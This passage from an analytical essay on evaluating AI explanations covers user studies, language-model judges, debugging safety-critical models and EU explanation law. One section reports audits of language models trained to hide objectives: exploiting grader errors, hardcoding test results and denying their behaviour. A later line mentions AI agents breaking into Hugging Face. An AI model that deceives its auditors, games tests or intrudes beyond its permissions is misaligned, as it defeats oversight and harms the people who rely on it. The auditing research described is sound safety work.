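| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The variants with the best deletion and insertion scores were among those that participants found most confusing. Across individual cases, none of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when the attributions were concentrated on few features, although researchers often assume such explanations are easier to understand. However, the charts showed at most four features, so participants did not see how long the full explanations were.

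None of the eight variants reliably changed accuracy, but all had confidence ratios above 1, and confidence rose most with three of them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. They infer this from the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is less direct evidence than a count of the wrong recommendations people accepted. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the zero variant, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so an analyst who is right 80% of the time without explanations could be right anywhere from 74% to 86% of the time with them.

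The study is good evidence against using these metrics as substitutes for ratings of clarity. It is weaker evidence on whether the metrics could identify explanations that improve decisions, because no variant improved decisions and the researchers compared the metrics only with clarity and confidence. The study also does not discredit deletion and insertion as tests of faithfulness, since a faithful explanation of a complicated model may well be confusing.

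### How rarely researchers test explanations with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "explainable AI". Of these, 253 also contained a term that suggested tests with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three reviewers scored each of the 253 papers and excluded 16 as off topic. They found that 128 of the rest had tested an explanation method with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

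This figure is probably too low. The second search looked for words such as "human" or "user" directly before words such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but not before "study", so it would miss a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may be imprecise but point out that even ten times as many tests would raise the share to only 7%. Nauta and colleagues' share of one in five is not comparable, because they counted only papers that introduced an explanation method, while Suh and colleagues also included papers that merely apply an existing one, where there is less reason to test it.

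Of the 237 relevant papers, 109 used the language of human testing but did not test their explanations on people. Some authors argued that their method was explainable by design. Others thought it was enough to have trained their method on data from people or compared its explanations with human annotations.

Many of the tests that did take place were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Some used only two or three experts, while many others recruited students for systems meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Many only asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, a test that an empty explanation could pass, or had them choose between the new explanation and one with obvious errors, which almost any explanation could pass.

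Cost is one reason for these shortcuts, but the amount depends on who takes part. In a September 2026 study of explanation quality, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues paid 48 people £6.50 each for a survey of 20 to 30 minutes, or £312 in total. Most researchers can afford that. Experts are harder to find, and Suh and colleagues note that those who did not help to build the system are especially scarce. Yet experts who did help to build it can greatly overestimate how well they understand it.

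### Language models as judges

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could rate explanations in place of people. In their framework, *XAI-ARENA*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 receives an explanation, some information about the task and the model, and a role such as manager or end user. It rates the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 produced 17,252 sets of ratings. Collecting as many from people would cost nearly £19,000 at the rate paid in their survey, in which each person rated six explanations.

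To check the machine ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had the 48 participants rate explanations of one case, in which a model predicted whether a customer would leave a telephone company. The comparison used four text explanations, two made with SHAP and two with DiCE, which looks for small changes to the input that would change the output. They averaged the ratings of each explanation on each dimension, which gave 32 pairs of human and machine averages. The rank correlation was 0.693, which they describe as a strong positive association.

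This correlation mixes two kinds of agreement. Suppose that people and GPT-5.4 both gave every explanation a 6 for clarity and a 3 for transparency. The correlation would be high, but neither would have distinguished a good explanation from a bad one. Anyone who wants to choose between explanations needs the two to agree within each dimension, and there the results vary widely:

| Dimension | Rank correlation over the four explanations |
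|---|---|
| Perceived simplicity | 1.000 |
| Transparency | 1.000 |
| Faithfulness | 0.800 |
| Interpretability | 0.632 |
| Clarity | 0.389 |
| Actionability | −0.894 |

On actionability, GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in almost the opposite order to people. But four explanations are too few to trust either the high or the low correlations, since two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the separate correlations exploratory and recommend the method for screening large numbers of explanations, with people checking the results.

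GPT-5.4 gave its lowest ratings when it played an end user without technical knowledge. This seems plausible, but the comparison with people averaged the ratings over all the roles, so it does not show whether real end users would give similar ratings.

Another problem is that the faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME correlated strongly with the stability of the attributions (up to 0.749) but hardly at all with a deletion score (−0.127). GPT-5.4 saw the explanation and a description of the model but could not run the model, so it could not directly check whether the explanation was faithful. The human participants could not check this either, so their agreement with GPT-5.4 on faithfulness concerns only how plausible the explanations seemed.

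The study also compared ratings only with other ratings. Shymanski and colleagues found that people could be as satisfied with an agent that gave empty explanations as with one that taught them something. A language model that reproduced such ratings perfectly would make the same mistake. A stricter test would be to have a language model predict which explanations improve people's decisions, then run the experiment and compare the results with the predictions.

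## Finding faults in safety-critical models

An engineer debugging a model has to decide whether it is fit for use at all, not whether to follow it in a single case. She is often looking for a wrong cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but will not always do so in use. A model that relies on such a cue can pass every accuracy test until conditions change, so she wants to find the cue before then.

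### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another system learned rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

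Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment greatly lowered their risk. A hospital that relied on the model's predictions to send them home would have withheld that care. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see.

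For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model of the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each fᵢ is a curve for one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a chart for a pair of features. Asthma has its own term, so a doctor who reads through all the terms will come across the effect even if she never suspected it. She can also correct that term and leave the rest of the model alone.

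Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. In 2022, Mattioli and colleagues defined a machine-learning bug as any imperfection that makes a model's output differ from the reference output. By that definition, the pneumonia model had no bug, because its predictions for asthma patients matched the recorded deaths. Finding the fault required a readable model and a reader who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

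### Source tags and hospital markers

Heatmaps have exposed wrong cues in image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses. In many pictures, heatmaps made with relevance propagation highlighted a corner tag naming the photograph's source instead of the horse. Many of the horse photographs in the training data carried this tag. When the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". The test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags, so the classifier's accuracy on them did not reveal the fault.

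DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, studied networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on new images from the sources used in training but much worse on images from other hospitals, which revealed a fault. Heatmaps suggested the cause. They often highlighted markers near the edge of the image, such as the letters that label a patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differs between hospitals.

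*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar network that was trained to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. Such cases show that explanations can expose a wrong cue, but not how often they miss one, because undetected faults can't be counted. Researchers therefore plant faults deliberately to measure how often explanations miss them.

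### Planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested four kinds of fault in image classifiers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They put every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, flipped the labels of a tenth of the training images, replaced trained weights with random ones, and gave networks images unlike those they were trained on. The network trained on the altered backgrounds learned to rely on them. On pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals, it chose the class that went with the background 97% of the time.

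Most of the 15 explainers correctly put much of their weight on the background. They were far less useful for mislabelled images. When a network had been trained on an image with the wrong label, its heatmap for that image looked much like the heatmap from a network trained with the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical). Other kinds of explanation may work better for this fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cites an experiment in which Koh and Liang flipped a tenth of the labels and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, to find mislabelled images.

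Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people would notice the faults by asking 54 participants to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Heatmap | Sound model | Background fault | Wrong training labels |
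|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad (averages the gradients of noisy copies) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

For the background fault, most participants said that the heatmap did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected the model with wrong training labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that it predicted the wrong breeds. The researchers caution that this result may be specific to dogs, since wrong predictions would be harder to spot on a task that people know less well.

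In all of these tests, the researchers knew what they had planted. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for reading knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog pictures. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

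When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps of faulty networks highlighted it, but so did the heatmaps of sound networks that ignored the tag. The similarity between a sound network's heatmap and a map showing only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. An engineer who took a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would reject sound models as well. The heatmaps of faulty networks also did not reliably reveal the blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

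If the engineer does not know about the tag, she may look only at images without it. The researchers compared the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks for such images and concluded that they would not alert her. The results only partly support this, because the heatmaps for hand X-rays did differ. Their similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the four explainers, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But an engineer with one model has no sound version to compare it with, and two networks' heatmaps may differ for harmless reasons. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues, but it faces the same difficulty because it also compares explanations from faulty and sound models.

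The study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible wrong cues. Some participants saw heatmaps, others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The table gives the median recommendations on the same scale from 1 to 5.

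| Participants saw | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject a faulty model, and that only concept scores led warned participants to do so. The median ratings can be read slightly more favorably, since unwarned participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The warning did not widen this gap, but it lowered the ratings of both models by a point among participants who saw concept scores. It may therefore have made them more suspicious without making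 them better at telling the models apart, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can pick an X-ray with a tag and look at its heatmap. If she suspects nothing, she has to come across a tagged image by chance. If 1% of the images have a tag and she inspects 50 heatmaps, she has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one tagged image, and she must then realise that the tag should not matter. Concept scores don't help here, because somebody has to name the concept first.

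Lapuschkin and colleagues reduced the role of chance in finding faults by having a program group a whole dataset's heatmaps by similarity, so a person only had to look at each group. A readable model reduces it further because a person can check the complete list of its terms. But this works only if the features mean something to the reader, as a doctor can interpret a curve for asthma but not one for a single pixel.

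The engineer can check a suspicion without an explanation by pasting the tag onto other images and seeing whether the predictions change, as the researchers did to sort their networks into faulty and sound. This test is also better evidence than a heatmap. Suppose an engineer suspects that the obstacle alarm, max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 · x₃, ignores its second camera. At (1, 0.9, 1), the gradient and occlusion both give that camera a score of 0, as if she were right. But if she switches off the other two sensors and runs the alarm at (0, 0.9, 0), the output is 0.9, so the alarm does use the camera.

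An engineer who finds a real fault then has to repair it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* proposes scoring explanations by how much test performance improves after users remove features or mark errors in the explanations. This would reward explanations that lead to working repairs, but the score depends on the test data. If engineers stopped the horse classifier from using the source tag, its accuracy on photographs from the same collection could well fall, and the score would count a successful repair as a failure.

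### Searching language models for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic grader that rewarded it during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and had no access to its internals or training data.

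A game with four teams and one model is too small to rank the tools, and it cannot be repeated with people who already know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company, and was further trained not to admit it. The agent investigates a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if at least one is right.

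With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools worked without access to the model's internals. One of them, which used a second model to write many plain-text openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with some targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

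One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent exposed it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation led it to ask about AI policy. Another model faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed relevant features here too, about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one.

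A tool may also seem to help when asking the model would have worked as well. To rule this out, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that used one to four of ten fields. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false one confidently. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted the model's other decisions.

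When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which fields determined the decision, whereas most other tools mainly reflected which fields were present and their values. The gain is small for such simple rules, although an agent with only ten examples may know which fields matter without knowing the thresholds.

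Researchers implanted all of these behaviours through narrow extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that finds such behaviours would also find ones that arise naturally. Narrow training may leave traces that are easier to read.

### Explanations and ordinary tests

Engineers usually test a model on data set aside before training. Mattioli and colleagues warn that this may miss rare cases, and that the test data for a critical system must cover all the relevant operating conditions, which could take millions of samples in the worst case. Engineers can do better by leaving a whole condition out of training, such as one hospital, one type of scanner or all drives in snow, and testing the model on it. A drop in accuracy then reveals a fault even if nobody suspected the cue, as happened with the chest X-rays. But someone has to think of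 varying the right condition, and the drop does not identify the cause.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, compared an explainer with a purpose-written test. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or dependency, then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy. One kind of flaw lowered the predicted log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of patients, which turns a 50% risk into 27%. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and a third added a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value of a variable such as age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited each model three times by sending it data for invented patients and reading the predictions.

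It found 23 of the 24 flaws in all three runs and missed the smallest reversal every time. One flaw it found reversed the effect of unconsciousness. This changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but by an average of 3.85 in log-odds. For a patient with a true risk of 90%, a fall of that size would give a prediction of 16%. A fault in 1% of cases can lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, so it could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary accuracy test.

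A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. They knew which three kinds to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply itself. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment is closer to confirming a suspected flaw than to discovering one. Liu and Yang acknowledge that they did not test what the auditor finds when its instructions don't name the kind of flaw.

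Of the auditor's 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a check the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. When a model had a planted flaw, the auditor almost always listed that flaw first. On models without a planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs still listed at least one problem, and the first one passed the check in only 6 runs. An engineer who does not know whether her model is flawed would therefore have to check the top of the list, which she can do by querying the model again.

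## Accountability in safety-critical settings

An engineer who doubts an explanation can query the model again, but most other people who need explanations cannot. A driver has no time, an accident investigator may have only the data the system recorded, and a rejected loan applicant has no access to the bank's model. They need explanations for accountability, meaning that someone has to answer for what a system did.

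### Four people asking about one pedestrian

Mattioli and colleagues want engineers to characterise what each branch of a self-driving car's network contributes to detecting a pedestrian, but they do not discuss who would use this information. If a test car brakes too late for a woman crossing a dark road, at least four people could ask for an explanation. Knowing what each branch contributed would help some of them much more than others.

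The operator is the safety driver behind the wheel. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres per second, so she has no time to study branch contributions or a heatmap. She needs a timely signal that the car's perception system has low confidence in its output, or that the car has left the conditions it was designed for.

The certifier decides, months earlier, whether the car may use public roads. An explanation of one detection is of little use to him, because he has to know in which conditions detection works. Awadid and colleagues write that engineers can assess trustworthiness only if they have clearly defined the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should operate. For many prototypes, engineers leave it vague or equate it with whatever the training data covered. Branch contributions could help the certifier if engineers averaged them over thousands of scenes.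 He might learn, for instance, that detection at night depends almost entirely on the infrared branch, so the car would detect almost nothing at night if the infrared sensor broke.

An accident investigator has to reconstruct a single event. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification kept changing, and each time, the software ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The investigators could establish this from recorded data and the system's design, without a heatmap showing which parts of the input influenced each classification.

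Branch contributions would give an investigator only part of the answer. Suppose the obstacle alarm, max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 · x₃, sounds when its output is at least 1, and it stayed silent at (0.6, 0.7, 0.4), where the output is 0.9. The Shapley values, (0.3, 0.4, 0.2), add up to the output but do not show what would have set off the alarm. The investigator can find out by running the alarm again with other readings. With the other readings unchanged, 0.8 from either camera or 0.6 from the radar would have been enough.

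The woman or her family, as the affected party, want to know who was at fault and whether they have a claim. It would help them to learn that the company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, as Uber had in Tempe. No explanation of the network would reveal this, because people at the company made that decision.

### Requirements before and during use

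Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems (providers) to make them "sufficiently transparent" for those who use them (deployers) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must give the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Providers must also describe, but only "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. They do not have to give a figure for the quality of explanations.

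Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system in use be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

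Adding an explanation to satisfy Article 14 could weaken oversight. In the study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists given heatmaps became more accurate overall but overruled fewer wrong recommendations. A provider who reported only accuracy would miss this decline in the ability that human oversight is meant to secure.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

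A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

The pedestrian detector falls largely outside these articles, because cars and aircraft are among the products regulated mainly by their own sector's laws. The European Parliament and Council expect those laws to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". For aviation, the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. This leaves considerable room to decide what an explanation in a cockpit should look like.

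The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. EASA describes explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

EASA separates the explanations that pilots and other users need during operation from those that developers, authorities and accident investigators need before or after it. Applicants should identify who needs an explanation and for what purpose, and the system should record the data needed to explain its behaviour later. This division suits three of the four groups that ask for explanations. It also does not assume that a pilot would benefit from the same detailed output as an investigator.

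In November 2025, EASA began turning this approach into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of complying with them. Like the guidance, it specifies what kinds of evidence applicants should provide but sets no minimum score for an explanation.

### What a person can demand after a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most systems listed in Annex III, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the deployer must provide the explanation, a bank that rejects a loan application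 cannot simply refer the applicant to the company that built the model, although it may depend on that company for the information.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter of the Act from the rules it did postpone. On a plain reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But its right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

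Consumer groups judge such explanations by what people can do with them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86, and its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. An AlgoSoc opinion piece predicts that it will have limited practical effect, partly because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains an equivalent right.

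The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

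The ruling includes two of the surveys' criteria without naming them. An explanation has to be faithful because it must describe the principles "actually applied", and it has to suit its reader because it must be intelligible. The Court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the investigator that a camera reading of 0.8 would have set off the alarm.

The Court also ruled that a company seeking to protect a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An expert can therefore check the technical details while the applicant receives a shorter account.

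Neither right would help the woman on the dark road much. Annex III does not cover a car's decision to brake. It does list safety components for managing road traffic, but Article 86 excludes them. She would have to claim damages instead. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form.

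### Judging explanations without a threshold

Two further documents offer guidance without legal force. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also known as NIST IR 8312, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out these principles:

- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
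- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why or how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, because a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong decision. The principle of knowledge limits matters most to the operator, who may have to take over before she could receive any explanation of a detection.

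*ISO/IEC TS 6254* (2025) describes explanation methods and relates them to the objectives of different stakeholders over a system's life cycle. It is a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses for subjects still under development.

None of these texts sets a measurable threshold for explanation quality. The table shows which standard each uses instead and who judges whether a system meets it.

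| Text | Standard for the explanation | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Enables people to interpret and use the output correctly | The provider or an independent assessor before sale, then market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Clear and meaningful | Market surveillance authorities and courts |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Intelligible and true to the procedure applied | Data protection authorities and courts |
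| EASA's guidance and 2025 proposal | Understandable, reliable, relevant and timely | EASA and national aviation authorities |
| NIST IR 8312 | Meaningful and accurate | Nobody, as it is voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Suited to the stakeholder's objective | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires its use |

The Omnibus makes the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. National authorities supervise most others. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain a system's documentation through these authorities if they need it for their work. An equality body could then investigate a pattern across many applicants that no single applicant could see from her own explanation.

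Seth and Sankarapu argue that without reliable metrics, it will be hard to ensure that systems comply with Article 13. But a threshold on an unsuitable metric could make matters worse. If a regulator accepted only explanations that beat random ones on the deletion test, it would accept the occlusion ranking for the alarm and reject the Shapley ranking. A rule based on the insertion test would do the opposite. Seth and Sankarapu also warn that companies could adjust the settings of an evaluation, or optimise explanations for a metric at the expense of accuracy about the model.

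A standard expressed in words can also work. Mattioli and colleagues write that vague definitions are not always a major obstacle, because AI and safety engineers may know enough to choose suitable thresholds for a given system. Courts likewise decide whether a driver took reasonable care without using a numerical scale. However, two competent assessors may disagree, and a company cannot be sure beforehand that its explanations will pass.

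The purpose of an explanation can also suggest how to test it. If people need explanations to contest decisions, an authority could plant an error in a set of loan files, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and count how many volunteers find it with and without the explanation. The law doesn't require this experiment, but it would produce a number directly relevant to the right to contest decisions.

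### Validation instead of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that explanations of single predictions cannot do what regulators and doctors expect of them. A heatmap on a chest X-ray may highlight the part of the lung where a doctor would look for pneumonia, but it does not show whether the network responded to a cloudy patch, the outline of the heart or a texture with no medical meaning. The doctor has to infer this, and she will tend to assume that the network responded to what she would have looked for. A reassuring heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is right.

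Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including tests on data from other hospitals and patient groups. Doctors prescribe some drugs, such as paracetamol, without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown them to be safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues still think explanations are useful for developing and auditing models, where people can look for patterns across many cases.

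This argument is strong for the certifier, who has to know how often the car misses pedestrians at night. A test on thousands of night scenes measures that directly. But validation can miss an error when the test data contain the same misleading pattern the model learned. It would have missed the pneumonia model's error about asthma, which doctors could spot in a readable rule. This reply supports readable models more than heatmaps, so much of the original argument still holds.

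The argument is weaker for the investigator and the affected person. Suppose validation showed that a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000. After a collision, an investigator could not tell from this figure whether the miss came from a dirty lens, a mislabelled training set or a fault the company already knew about. The cause can determine whether the garage, the developer or the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, a bank could not meet its duty under the GDPR by telling an applicant that its model is right 95% of the time, since she is entitled to know how it used her data.

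Needing an explanation does not make the available explainers reliable, as Ghassemi and colleagues could point out, but an investigator does not have to depend on attributions. She can clean up the blurred part of the recorded image, run the scene through the same version of the model again, and see whether the car now detects the pedestrian. This tests one possible cause of one failure, which neither a heatmap nor an average error rate does.

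### Explanations as evidence

An unfaithful explanation can make a bad decision easier to defend. Awadid and colleagues warn that it may hide a model's biases and create unwarranted trust. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, which closely tracks ethnic origin, but its explainer attributes the rejection to her short employment history. She may accept this reason and try to stay longer in her next job. Staff may also approve the refusal in good faith, leaving a reason on file that played no part in the decision.

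A company can also arrange this deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that LIME and SHAP often query a model with altered inputs that don't resemble real cases. A company can build a model that recognises such inputs and applies a harmless rule to them, while it discriminates against real applicants. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. An authority is more likely to detect the fraud if it compares the model's decisions on real files, or on altered files realistic enough to pass as real.

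Even a correct calculation can favour one side. Suppose that the obstacle alarm stopped a train for no reason at (1, 0.9, 1), and that different suppliers made the two cameras. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assigns all of the cameras' share to the first camera. If the baseline includes the second camera's dirty lens, most of that share goes to the second. Each supplier could present the calculation that favours it. An investigator would do better to fix the baseline before anyone knows the result, or to ask what would have prevented the alarm. In this case, silencing either camera alone would not have prevented it.

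After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators examined the agents' recorded reasoning. Such records can reveal plans and messages, but they cannot prove that the stated reasons were complete or that those reasons determined the agents' actions.

How well an organisation can later explain a decision depends on the records it kept. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, describes a clinician who overrides an AI system's confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may have to show what she saw on the screen, the confidence score, the model version and the other information available to her. A record that she clicked "reject" would prove that a person was involved, but not that she had a real chance to judge the case.

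Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs. Other articles of the Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If no other law requires longer storage, the company may have lawfully deleted the logs by the time a person sues a year after a decision.

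## Whether the scores can be combined into one

A regulator setting a minimum standard for explanations, or a buyer comparing two suppliers, would find one score easier to use than a dozen. To calculate it, someone has to decide how much each part of explainability counts, and also which explanation to score, because different explainers often produce different explanations of the same prediction.

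### How often explainers disagree

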